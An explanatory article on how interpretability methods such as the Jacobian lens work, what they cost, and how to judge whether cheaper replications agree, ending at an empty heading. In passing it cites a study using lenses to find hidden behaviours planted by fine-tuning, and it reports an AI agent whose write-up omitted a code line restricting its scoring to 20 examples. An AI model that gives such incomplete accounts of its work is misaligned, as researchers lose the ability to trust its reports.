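# Reproducing interpretability results at lower cost: whether published findings survive cheaper measurement methods

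## What interpretability studies measure and what the measurements cost

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents and computes between its input and its output. A language model such as Claude or GPT-2 consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights without anyone choosing what each one is for, so the developers can look up every number inside the model and still not know what it stands for. Interpretability researchers build tools to derive claims from such numbers, for instance that the model has computed at a certain point in a sentence that the animal being described is a spider.

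Many interpretability tools need a lot of computing, so other researchers checking a published claim often use fewer samples, a simpler tool or a smaller model. If their result differs, they have to decide what the difference means. That depends on what the original tool measured and why it needed so much computing.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take several tokens. For each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, whose length is the model's width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which the parts of the model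 exchange information.

The model then works through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the residual stream. They add to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, which is the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers up to and including ℓ have added. A model's activations are the values it computes for a particular prompt, unlike its weights, which stay the same for every prompt.

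After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalization, written "norm" below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction of the next token.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. A backward pass runs through them in reverse, starting from one chosen number at the output end, and computes how fast that number would change if each earlier activation changed a little. These rates of change are called gradients. Training also needs gradients for the weights, but most interpretability tools need them only for the activations. Computing only the activation gradients takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because each multiplication by a weight matrix has one counterpart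 in the backward pass. This makes the pass a convenient unit for measuring computation.

### Three lenses

A lens turns a residual-stream vector from a middle layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The oldest of the three lenses in common use, the logit lens, goes back to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It treats the middle-layer vector as if it were already the final one:

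logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This works only to the extent that the middle layers store a concept along the same direction as at the output. Since every layer adds to the same vector, the assumption is reasonable near the end of the network. In earlier layers the directions can be quite different, and the list of tokens often makes no sense.

The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a trained map. Each layer gets its own matrix A_ℓ and its own constant vector b_ℓ, together an affine map, which the lens applies before decoding:

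tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the decoded probabilities and the model's actual next-token prediction. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, started each map at the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, so its tuned lens began training as a logit lens.

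Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Their lens also has one matrix per layer, but the matrix comes from gradients and involves no training towards a target. Suppose that the vector at layer ℓ and position t moves slightly. The final residual stream then moves too, at that position and at the later ones. For small movements a table of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the relation completely: the entry in row i and column j states how much number i of the final vector changes per unit of change in number j of the middle one. The J-lens uses the average of these tables:

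J_ℓ = average, over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix I gives the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to search for hidden behaviours planted by fine-tuning, notes that the two lenses are therefore identical at the last layer, where J is I by definition.

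The J-lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts so that it captures more than the model's behavior on one of them. Suppose an entry of the Jacobian is 3 on one prompt and −1 on another. Each value partly reflects what the model was doing with the information in that text. The average over these two prompts is 1, and over many prompts the part that depends on the text tends to cancel, leaving the effect that the direction has in general. Researchers disagree about how many prompts this takes, and that number determines most of the computation required.

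Two details matter when reimplementing the method. The formula averages over the later positions t′, while the pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published sums over them. If every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have the same length, this difference only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalization removes. The formula and, by default, the pseudocode also use the final layer as the target, but the lens that Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

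The tuned lens and the J-lens can apply matrices of the same size in the same place, but they measure different things. The tuned lens gives the best guess at the model's next token from what is available at layer ℓ. The J-lens gives the tokens that the vector would make more likely, now or later, on average over contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to jump ahead to the answer, though the best lens varies with the model and the test.

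### Probes, dictionaries, patches and swaps

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment, from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a trained matrix, adds a constant and reads off the class. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use, but the model's later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues count this among the main limits of probing.

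Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to name a property beforehand. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions during training and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each direction stands for, usually from the texts in which it is most active.

Probes, SAEs and lenses read activations. To find out whether the model depends on what they read, researchers change an activation and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace the activation with the value it had on another prompt. Suppose a model completes one prompt with the capital of France and another with the capital of Italy. If copying a single vector from the Italian run into the French run changes "Paris" to "Rome", that vector carried information the answer depended on.

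A swap intervention is more selective because it leaves most of the vector unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues used it on intermediate concepts, which the model must work out to answer but which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For one of their prompts, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the answer is 8 and the intermediate concept is "spider". The swap to "ant" goes as follows.

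The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction in the residual stream, the J-lens vector for that token. Put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ then gives c = V⁺h, the two amounts of these directions that together come closest to h. The swap exchanges the two amounts (σ below) and writes the difference back:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

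A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the part of the vector at right angles to both directions doesn't change. After this edit at every token position, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6.

On 50 such two-step prompts, the swap brought the matching new answer to the top in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the vector for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would simply insert the new answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' own vectors at different depths. Swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping answers, which is hard to explain if the two were the same intervention.

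### Cost counted in passes

In the table, d is the model's width. "One-off cost" means work that somebody does once for each model (or, with probes, once for each property), after which anyone can use the result.

| Tool | One-off cost | Cost per prompt studied |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | 1 forward pass |
| Tuned lens | 1 forward pass per training prompt, plus the training of one affine map per layer | 1 forward pass |
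| J-lens | 1 forward pass and d backward passes per fitting prompt | 1 forward pass |
| Probe | 1 forward pass per labelled example, plus the training of a small classifier | 1 forward pass |
| SAE | Forward passes over a large body of text, plus the training of the dictionary and a description of each direction | 1 forward pass |
| Activation patching | None | 2 forward passes, plus 1 for each activation replaced |
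| Swap intervention | That of the lens that supplies the directions | 1 forward pass without the swap and 1 with it |

Training a tuned lens needs no backward pass through the model's layers, because its maps sit between a stored activation and the unembedding. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each activation it replaces, so a thorough study takes far more compute than a few tests. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so replacing every residual-stream vector for a 20-token prompt takes 480 forward passes. Attribution patching uses gradients to make a linear estimate of all 480 effects, with two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

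The J-lens has the d in its row because a backward pass starts from one number, and the final residual stream has d numbers. Each prompt therefore takes d backward passes, each of which yields one row of the Jacobian. The same passes give the matrices for every layer, because a backward pass to an early layer goes through all the later ones. The code also starts each pass from all token positions at once, so the number of position pairs does not multiply the number of passes.

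Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The same recipe on GPT-2 medium, which has a width of 1,024, takes 1,000 × 1,024 = 1,024,000 row-wise backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass, this is equivalent to running the model over 131 million tokens. Using 25 prompts reduces this to 25,600 passes, equivalent to about 3.3 million tokens. Programs usually compute several rows at a time, which uses the hardware more efficiently but doesn't change the amount of arithmetic.

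The compute required grows quickly with the size of the model. Doubling the width doubles the number of passes, and each pass takes about four times as much compute because the weight matrices in each layer have about four times as many entries. At equal depth, the total rises about eightfold. *jspace-lenses*, one person's upload to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a lens for a DeepSeek coding model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048. Each prompt took about nine minutes on an Apple M4 laptop, and the uploader stopped after one night, at 40 prompts. At that speed, 1,000 prompts would have taken 150 hours.

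Researchers look for savings in fitting J_ℓ because the other steps take much less compute. Once J_ℓ exists, reading a layer takes one extra matrix multiplication, and the 50-prompt swap experiment takes about a hundred forward passes per model. Some researchers still do the full fitting. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly, used the full 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, taken from the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103. Others avoid fitting where they can. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, used ready-made lenses for its Qwen and Llama models from Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools and data. The site's lens for a third model, Gemma, was fitted on the base version, before instruction tuning, so the researchers fitted their own main lens on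 the tuned version, using 100 text sequences.

Counting passes leaves out the researcher's time, which is a large part of the resources that SAEs and probes require. A person or program has to describe an SAE's directions one by one, and someone has to supply the labels for a probe.

### The July 2026 claims about Claude

Gurnee and colleagues claimed that Claude models have a small set of verbalizable representations, which are internal directions tied to words the model could go on to produce. They call this set the J-space and claimed that it serves functions that the rest of the activations mostly do not. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists the functions attributed to it. The model can report what is in the J-space, and it can bring a concept into it on instruction or, less successfully, keep one out. The model also uses the J-space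 for unspoken steps of reasoning, and many different tasks can draw on the same representation there. Fluent writing, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on it. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether the models have experiences.

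The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. For the claim about report, the researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. When they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but fell little on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The evidence is weaker for the claim that many tasks draw on one representation. In the example in Anthropic's summary, swapping "France" for "China" correctly changes the capital, language, continent and currency. Across sixteen such questions about countries,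 months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat these experiments on the same models. Fitting a J-lens requires computing gradients through the network, and a swap requires write access to the residual stream, so both need the weights. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and customers receive only text. The company did release the code, the prompts from the experiments and, with Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers therefore applied the method to models such as Qwen, Llama and GPT-2. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), published alongside the paper, includes Neel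 Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models, and most open models are probably much smaller than Claude. They wrote that they did not know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a smaller or less reliable one, or none. Failing to find such a workspace in GPT-2 medium with a J-lens would therefore not contradict their claims about Claude.

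## What it means for a finding to survive a cheaper measurement

A J-lens study of GPT-2 medium uses a different model from Anthropic's study of Claude, and usually different code and a different number of prompts. If the results differ, any of these changes could be the reason. Researchers have separate terms for different ways of repeating a study, but don't use them consistently.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

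A reproduction repeats a study on the same model, while a replication uses a different model or new data. A finding is robust to approximation if its conclusion stays the same when a cheaper estimate of the same quantity replaces the original measurement. Researchers can test this robustness by fitting a J-lens on the same model with 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Fitting one on Qwen with the full 1,000 prompts is a replication. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda and two co-workers changed both the model and the number of prompts at once, which is quick but makes a failure harder to explain.

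The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives similar definitions for science as a whole. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting them from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. A finding is generalizable if it also holds in other contexts or populations. If different models count as different populations, showing that a result from Claude also holds in Qwen is closer to generalization than to replication.

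Other fields use the words differently. A 2018 review by Barba, cited by the National Academies, found that some disciplines treat "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms, while others distinguish them but disagree about which is which. The Association for Computing Machinery used them the opposite way round in its 2016 terminology. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) follows the science of measurement, where reproducibility is the degree to which repeated measurements agree when conditions such as the operator or the location change. *Statistical Perspectives on Reproducibility* (Simkus, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of reproducibility. "Robustness" can also mean more than robustness to approximation. *Better Ways to Evaluate Research Results*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses it to mean that a finding persists under different experimental conditions of any kind.

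Interpretability researchers also use "replication" and "reproduction" inconsistently. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) uses "replication" for rerunning an experiment from its own code and instructions. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an automated research system, uses "reproduction" for a test in which the system receives only a paper's claim and has to design the experiments itself. Nanda uses both words for the same work on Qwen. It is therefore safer to check what a study changed than to rely on the term it uses.

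### Four claims in one paper

A paper usually makes several claims, and a cheaper measurement can support one while undermining another. Nanda identifies four claims in the July 2026 paper on Claude. The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" that holds some of the intermediate variables during a forward pass. The methodological claim is that the logit lens and the J-lens both find this space and that the J-lens is better at it. The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful, for instance to auditors investigating why a model behaved strangely. The philosophical claim is that the cognitive space is analogous to a global workspace.

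Nanda accepts the first claim, though not every detail about the properties of the space. He also accepts the second, is somewhat persuaded of the third, and has no strong opinion on the fourth.

The scientific claim depends least on the quality of the J-lens. Nanda cites a check in which Gurnee and colleagues estimated concept directions without the J-lens, by taking average differences between activations. On multi-step arithmetic, these directions worked in the same bands of layers as the J-lens directions. If a J-lens made with less compute gave poor results on that task, the evidence from average differences would not be affected.

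The methodological claim is a comparison between two tools, so a fairly small loss of accuracy can overturn it. Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of the J-lens, including one that counts effects only on the current token, and wrote that their qualitative results were robust to these choices. Nanda notes that in their quantitative tests, the single-token variants were only mildly better than the logit lens. Both statements can be true, because a variant can still show intermediate concepts in the middle layers while losing most of the measured advantage over the logit lens.

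The pragmatic claim depends on how often the lens gives false positives and how often it misses something important. Nanda expects many false positives even from the full J-lens, and a noisier lens would presumably produce more. The philosophical claim depends mostly on which properties a workspace must have. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the brain's workspace broadcasts through recurrent connections, which a transformer's forward pass lacks. Fitting the lens on more prompts would not change this difference.

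A lens made from few prompts may also be good enough for reading activations but not for changing them. Nanda expects errors in the directions to matter more in interventions than in reading. If the J-lens vector for "spider" is slightly wrong, "spider" may still come first in the ranked list. A swap, however, adds and subtracts the wrong part of the vector along with the right part, and the later layers use the result as input. A failed swap with a 25-prompt lens is therefore weaker evidence against the original claim than it might seem.

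### Six sources of disagreement

Two measurements of the same claim can disagree for six reasons, and collecting more data reliably helps with only one of them.

| Source | What differs | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | A program computes something other than what its description states | None |
| Sampling noise | The studies drew different examples from the same distribution | Shrinks |
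| Approximation bias | The cheap method overestimates or underestimates the reference measurement on average | None |
| Changed instrument | The methods measure different quantities, or the prompts are of a different kind | None |
| Changed model | The networks work differently | None |
| Changed score | The studies summarize the outputs with different formulas | None |

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much of the disagreement comes from sampling. They studied circuits, the sets of components and connections (edges) that researchers consider responsible for a task. To find a circuit, researchers score every edge on many inputs, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues treat the result as a statistical estimate that depends on which inputs were sampled. In GPT-2 small,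 they computed the exact effect of each edge on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, so even an exact measurement on one input is a poor guide to the average. With attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 independent inputs, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a relative error of 5%, and one equal to the mean gives 10%. The noisier method therefore needs four times as many inputs to be equally precise. The extra inputs are usually worth using, because the exact method takes two forward passes for every edge and every input. But Méloux and colleagues also found that the averages from attribution patching were generally lower than the exact ones, and adding inputs doesn't correct this bias.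 The order of the edges wouldn't change if the bias affected them all by the same factor, but it may not.

Some approximation bias shrinks with more computation per input. For example, one variant of attribution patching averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts, which captures more of the curvature that a single gradient misses. A study that varies only the number of prompts, and not the computation per prompt, can't detect this bias.

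More data also helps only if both studies draw from the same distribution, so the choice of prompts is part of the measurement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, using sentences built from different templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A thousand more sentences from one template would make the circuit for that template more certain, but no closer to those in the other group.

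Méloux and colleagues found a milder effect from paraphrasing, with circuits overlapping more than when they resampled the same data. However, they did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they compared circuits found on whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. How much the wording matters probably depends on the task.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two versions of a method for finding where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Both corrupt the prompt and then restore individual activations. One corrupts it by adding random noise to the subject's vectors, and the other by replacing the subject, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replacement. Across the settings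 tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Neither version is an estimate of the other, so testing more prompts would only make the difference between them more certain.

In the same study, researchers who scored the patches by the probability of the right answer could overlook components that work against it, because a probability already near zero has little room to fall. The difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one doesn't have this limit. Scores based on ratios can also mislead when the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues examined a common score for circuits, |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|, where Q is how much the output changes between two prompts. If the model's change is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.7, the score is 0.125, which is good. If the changes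 are 0.02 and 0.12, the absolute gap is the same but the score is 5. They concluded that extremely bad scores often come from the score's definition rather than from a defective circuit.

Real disagreements often have several sources at once. Bai and colleagues describe an AI agent that repeated a study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit. A rerun gave 0.72. The samples differed because a line in the agent's code, which its report did not mention, limited scoring to the first 20 examples, while the rerun used the whole dataset. Nanda gave "experimenter error or worse model capabilities" as possible reasons for two failures on Qwen, and the failures alone are not enough to tell which it was. Researchers can find out by changing one thing at a time, for instance by comparing the cheaper and the full method on the same small model before moving to another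 one.

### Four tests of agreement

The strictest test is whether the values are equal. This makes sense for a reproduction that reruns the same code on the same data, where the numbers should match exactly or nearly so. For less exact repeats, Belz recommends the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for small samples. With only two values, it is almost exactly their difference divided by their mean. For 0.66 and 0.72, this is 8.7%. Belz considers values below about 1% good for automatic metrics when the outputs and all the experimental conditions are the same. A value of 8.7% suggests that something differed, which was the case here. Yet the two acronym circuits overlapped, so the main finding may have survived.

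Rank correlation is more lenient, as it ignores the values and compares only their order. Suppose a model has 100 components and the reference measurement ranks them by importance. A cheap method gets the order of 99 of them right but puts the most important one last. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is the number of components. The misplaced component moves from rank 1 to rank 100, so its d² is 99² = 9,801. Each of the others moves up by one place, which adds 99. The sum is 9,900, and

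ρ = 1 − 59,400 / 999,900 ≈ 0.94

The cheaper method ranks the wrong component as most important, even though most readers would take 0.94 as a sign that it works. A method can also rank the important components correctly and still have a low rank correlation. If it puts the ten most important components in the right order and shuffles the remaining 90 at random, its rank correlation is only about 0.27 on average, because most of the ranks belong to components that nobody cares about.

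| Test | Most important component last, other 99 in order | Top ten in order, other 90 shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Pairs of components in the same order | 98% | 60% |
| Overlap of the top ten | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Finds the most important component | No | Yes |

Pearson's correlation may reveal the mistake because it uses the values themselves. If the most important component has an effect of 1, the others range evenly from 0.099 down to 0.001, and the lower-compute method gives the first one a score of 0, Pearson's correlation is only about 0.12. It would be much higher if all the effects were of similar size. It is therefore worth reporting both correlations, along with a plot of the scores.

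Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked components, which is often closer to what researchers want to know. Circuit studies usually express it as the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets with replacement and got an average index of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. That threshold would not catch the problem in the 100-component example, where the two top tens have an index of 9/11, or 0.82. It is also very strict for small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges reach only 0.75. An overlap figure should therefore come with the size of the sets and a list of what is missing.

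The last test is whether the two measurements support the same conclusion. For comparisons between systems, Belz proposes calculating the share of pairs that rank in the same order in both experiments. In general, though, researchers have to state the conclusion before they can test it. The National Academies recommend specifying which attribute of the original result matters, such as the direction of an effect, its size or whether it exceeds a threshold. The choice can greatly change how many findings count as replicated. In one project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect. A later analysis of the same data counted a study as replicated if the original effect was compatible with the uncertainty of the repeat, and 77% met that criterion.

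Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of a gradient-based circuit-finding method on an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, using a task where the model completes a year with a later one. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of inputs, so they were about equally good. But one of the six had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. The conclusion that a small circuit can do much of the task would therefore survive a switch between these versions, but the conclusion about which edges do it would not. Neither version is necessarily wrong, because several different circuits can reproduce a behavior equally well. In that case, even unlimited data would not single one out.

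### How much disagreement to expect

A correlation of 0.9 between a cheap method and an expensive one may be poor or as high as can be expected, depending on the expensive method's noise floor, which is how much its results differ between two runs on separate samples. A researcher with only one dataset can estimate this by randomly splitting the prompts into two halves, running the method on each and comparing the results. Because each half has only half the data, the results will differ more than those of two full-size runs would, by a factor of about 1.4 if the scores are simple averages.

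The cheap method has a noise floor of its own. Suppose two runs of the reference method on separate prompts typically differ by 0.04 per component (as a root mean square), and two runs of the cheap one by 0.06. If the cheap method has no bias, a cheap run and a reference run on separate prompts should differ by

√((0.04² + 0.06²) / 2) ≈ 0.05

If the two methods' results differ by 0.10, sampling noise can't explain all of it, and the remainder, √(0.10² − 0.051²) or about 0.09, must come from one of the other five sources. Running both methods on the same prompts is better still, because some of the noise is then common to both and cancels in the comparison.

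Comparing split halves of a cheaper method's data measures only noise, because both halves can share the same bias and still agree perfectly. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target on which all the arrows land close together but far from the center. The reference measurement may be biased too. Nanda regards the J-lens as an approximation to the cognitive space, so even a perfect match with a 1,000-prompt lens would only show that the cheaper lens is an equally good approximation.

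A nonsignificant difference between two methods does not show that they are equivalent, though it is often read that way. Suppose a swap succeeds on 35 of 50 prompts with the full lens and on 30 of 50 other prompts with a lower-compute lens. The difference of 10 percentage points is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 9 points to a loss of about 29, so the lower-compute lens could be slightly better or much worse. Using fewer prompts would make a significant result even less likely, but would not provide better evidence of equivalence.

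To show equivalence, researchers need to choose a margin, the largest difference that would leave the conclusion intact, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With a margin of 10 points and a success rate of about 70%, this takes about 160 prompts per lens even if the two observed rates are identical. Comparing the lenses on the same prompts can reduce that number.

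The right margin depends on the claim. Gurnee and colleagues found a contrast of 59% against 5% between swaps inside and outside the J-space, which would still be large if a cheaper lens lowered the first figure by 10 points. If the claim were that the J-lens beats another lens by 5 points, the same loss would reverse it. Researchers should also set the margin before they see the results, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that the data satisfy.

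Some comparisons will have no clear outcome. The National Academies suggest calling a result replicated above a high threshold of similarity, not replicated below a low one, and "indeterminate" in between. A small study may only be able to produce indeterminate results. They also mention a concern that judging agreement by overlapping uncertainties rewards imprecise studies, because wide intervals overlap with almost anything. Requiring the interval to fit inside an equivalence margin removes this incentive, because a wide interval won't fit.

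## Errors in reimplemented code and mismatched released files

A replication can fail because of a mistake in the replicator's own code, and adding prompts won't reveal it. With a J-lens, such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, because the output is a list of words and people can often find meaning in a slightly wrong list. It therefore makes sense to test the new code in parts before doubting the original finding, starting with the parts where the right answer is known exactly.

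### Exact checks

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens must return the same output as the logit lens. Multiplying a vector by the identity introduces no rounding, so any difference points to an error. A reimplementation for GPT-2 small passed this check, and the largest difference was zero. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Apple computers by the GitHub user avalur, also passed on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

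However, the two lenses share their decoding code, so a mistake there affects both equally and the check can't detect it. avalur therefore also decoded the model's final residual stream and compared the scores with the model's own output. The largest difference was again zero on all four models. Gemma 2 is a good test case because it limits its scores with the function 30·tanh(x/30). Code that omitted this step would still rank the tokens correctly, since the function preserves their order, but the probabilities would be wrong.

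Neither check involves a fitted J_ℓ. That matrix has a known value at the target layer, the layer whose vector the derivatives describe. Each vector there affects only itself, so J_ℓ must be the identity or a multiple of it. Which multiple depends on how the program averages. A prompt with S positions has S(S+1)/2 pairs with t′ ≥ t. At the target layer the Jacobian is the identity for the S pairs with t′ = t and zero for all the others, so the average over pairs is the identity times

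S / (S(S+1)/2) = 2/(S+1)

The code in *JLence* averages over pairs and returned exactly this value, which is about 0.016 for prompts of 128 positions. Anthropic's code sums over t′ before averaging over t, which gives 1. Two correct programs can therefore produce matrices that differ in size by a factor of 64.5. The factor doesn't affect readings or swaps, but it matters when a researcher adds a fixed multiple of a J-lens vector to an activation. A steering strength copied from one program to the other can be far too large or too small.

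### Finite differences

To check the derivatives at other layers, replicators change the activation slightly and measure what happens. They pick a direction v and a small step ε, run the model with the activation moved by ε in each direction, and compare the result with the matrix's prediction:

Jv ≈ (F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)) / 2ε

F denotes the layers between h and the target, and J is their Jacobian. The two sides never agree perfectly. If ε is too large, the curvature of F makes them differ. If it is too small, the two outputs are almost the same and rounding destroys much of their difference. The usual 32-bit format stores numbers near 10,000 to about the nearest 0.001. If the two outputs differ by 0.01, rounding can change that difference by up to 10%. A step ten times as large reduces this maximum error to 1%.

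On Gemma-2-9b, the largest model in *JLence*, the discrepancy fell from 33% at a step size of ε = 0.001 to 7% at 0.01 and 0.49% at 0.1. Larger models tend to have larger activations, so they need larger steps. With suitable steps, avalur obtained discrepancies of 0.5 to 2.1% across the four models. The GPT-2 reimplementation had a largest relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. It used 64-bit numbers because rounding in the 32-bit format swamped the signal in late layers. Most of the gap between the two programs probably comes from this difference in number format, so the smaller error doesn't make the GPT-2 reimplementation the better program.

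A replicator who gets a 7% discrepancy can find the cause by trying several step sizes ε. As ε grows, rounding error shrinks and curvature error increases, but a mistake in the gradient code leaves a discrepancy at every ε. The check also catches a known fault on Apple's graphics hardware, where some of the software's shortcuts for computing Jacobians can return zeros without an error message.

### Mistakes that produce plausible output

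Finite differences show whether a derivative is correct, but not whether it is the derivative that the original study used. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of files for 24 training checkpoints of an open model, documents how much can go wrong here. The uploader needed several attempts to get four conventions right:

- "Layer ℓ" means the vector that leaves block ℓ of the network. Capturing the vector that enters it gives the lens for the neighbouring layer.
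- The target is the second-last layer.
- The average leaves out the first four source positions and the last one. The last position has no later positions to affect, so including it adds a matrix close to the identity.
- The program averages within each prompt first and then across prompts. Pooling all positions would give long prompts more weight.

None of the faulty versions crashed or gave obviously strange results. The uploader found the errors only by comparing the output with a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B. With the layer off by one, the cosine similarity between the two was still 0.96, a difference that could be mistaken for ordinary sampling noise. The corrected code reached 0.9984 across the vectors for 12 tokens, and the vectors' lengths agreed to within 0.2%.

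Part of the 0.96 cosine comes from the residual stream, which carries every vector forward, so each J_ℓ contains the identity plus whatever the layers add. Suppose two models turn v into v + a and v + b, where a and b are as long as v and orthogonal to v and to each other. The cosine between the results is then 0.5. The uploader measured 0.509 between the trained Olmo model and a randomly initialized one, and 0.008 after subtracting v from both results. If a and b are as long as v and orthogonal to it, but not necessarily to each other, a raw cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a cosine of 0.92 between a and b.

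An off-by-one error in the layer number may not matter much when checking only whether "spider" appears somewhere in the middle of the network. It matters more for claims about depth, such as Gurnee and colleagues' finding that swapping intermediate concepts takes effect at earlier layers than swapping answers.

The best way to detect such errors is to run the new program and the released one on the same model and the same text. *Silent Dissent* did this with its own version of Anthropic's code and found agreement to 10⁻⁸. A comparison with a downloaded lens usually can't be that close, because the number format or the exact text may differ. Running both programs takes little computing, since one prompt is enough to show whether they calculate the same thing. On GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, one prompt takes 768 backward passes per program. avalur worked from a written description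 of the method, and the four checks in *JLence* don't include a comparison with Anthropic's code, so they would all pass even if the program left the wrong positions out of the average.

Using the released code from the start avoids these problems, but any mistake in it then carries over into every replication. Writing the code independently gives some protection, but less if the replicator adjusts it until it matches the original, as happened with the Olmo lenses, because the adjustments could also copy a mistake.

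### Running the published test prompts

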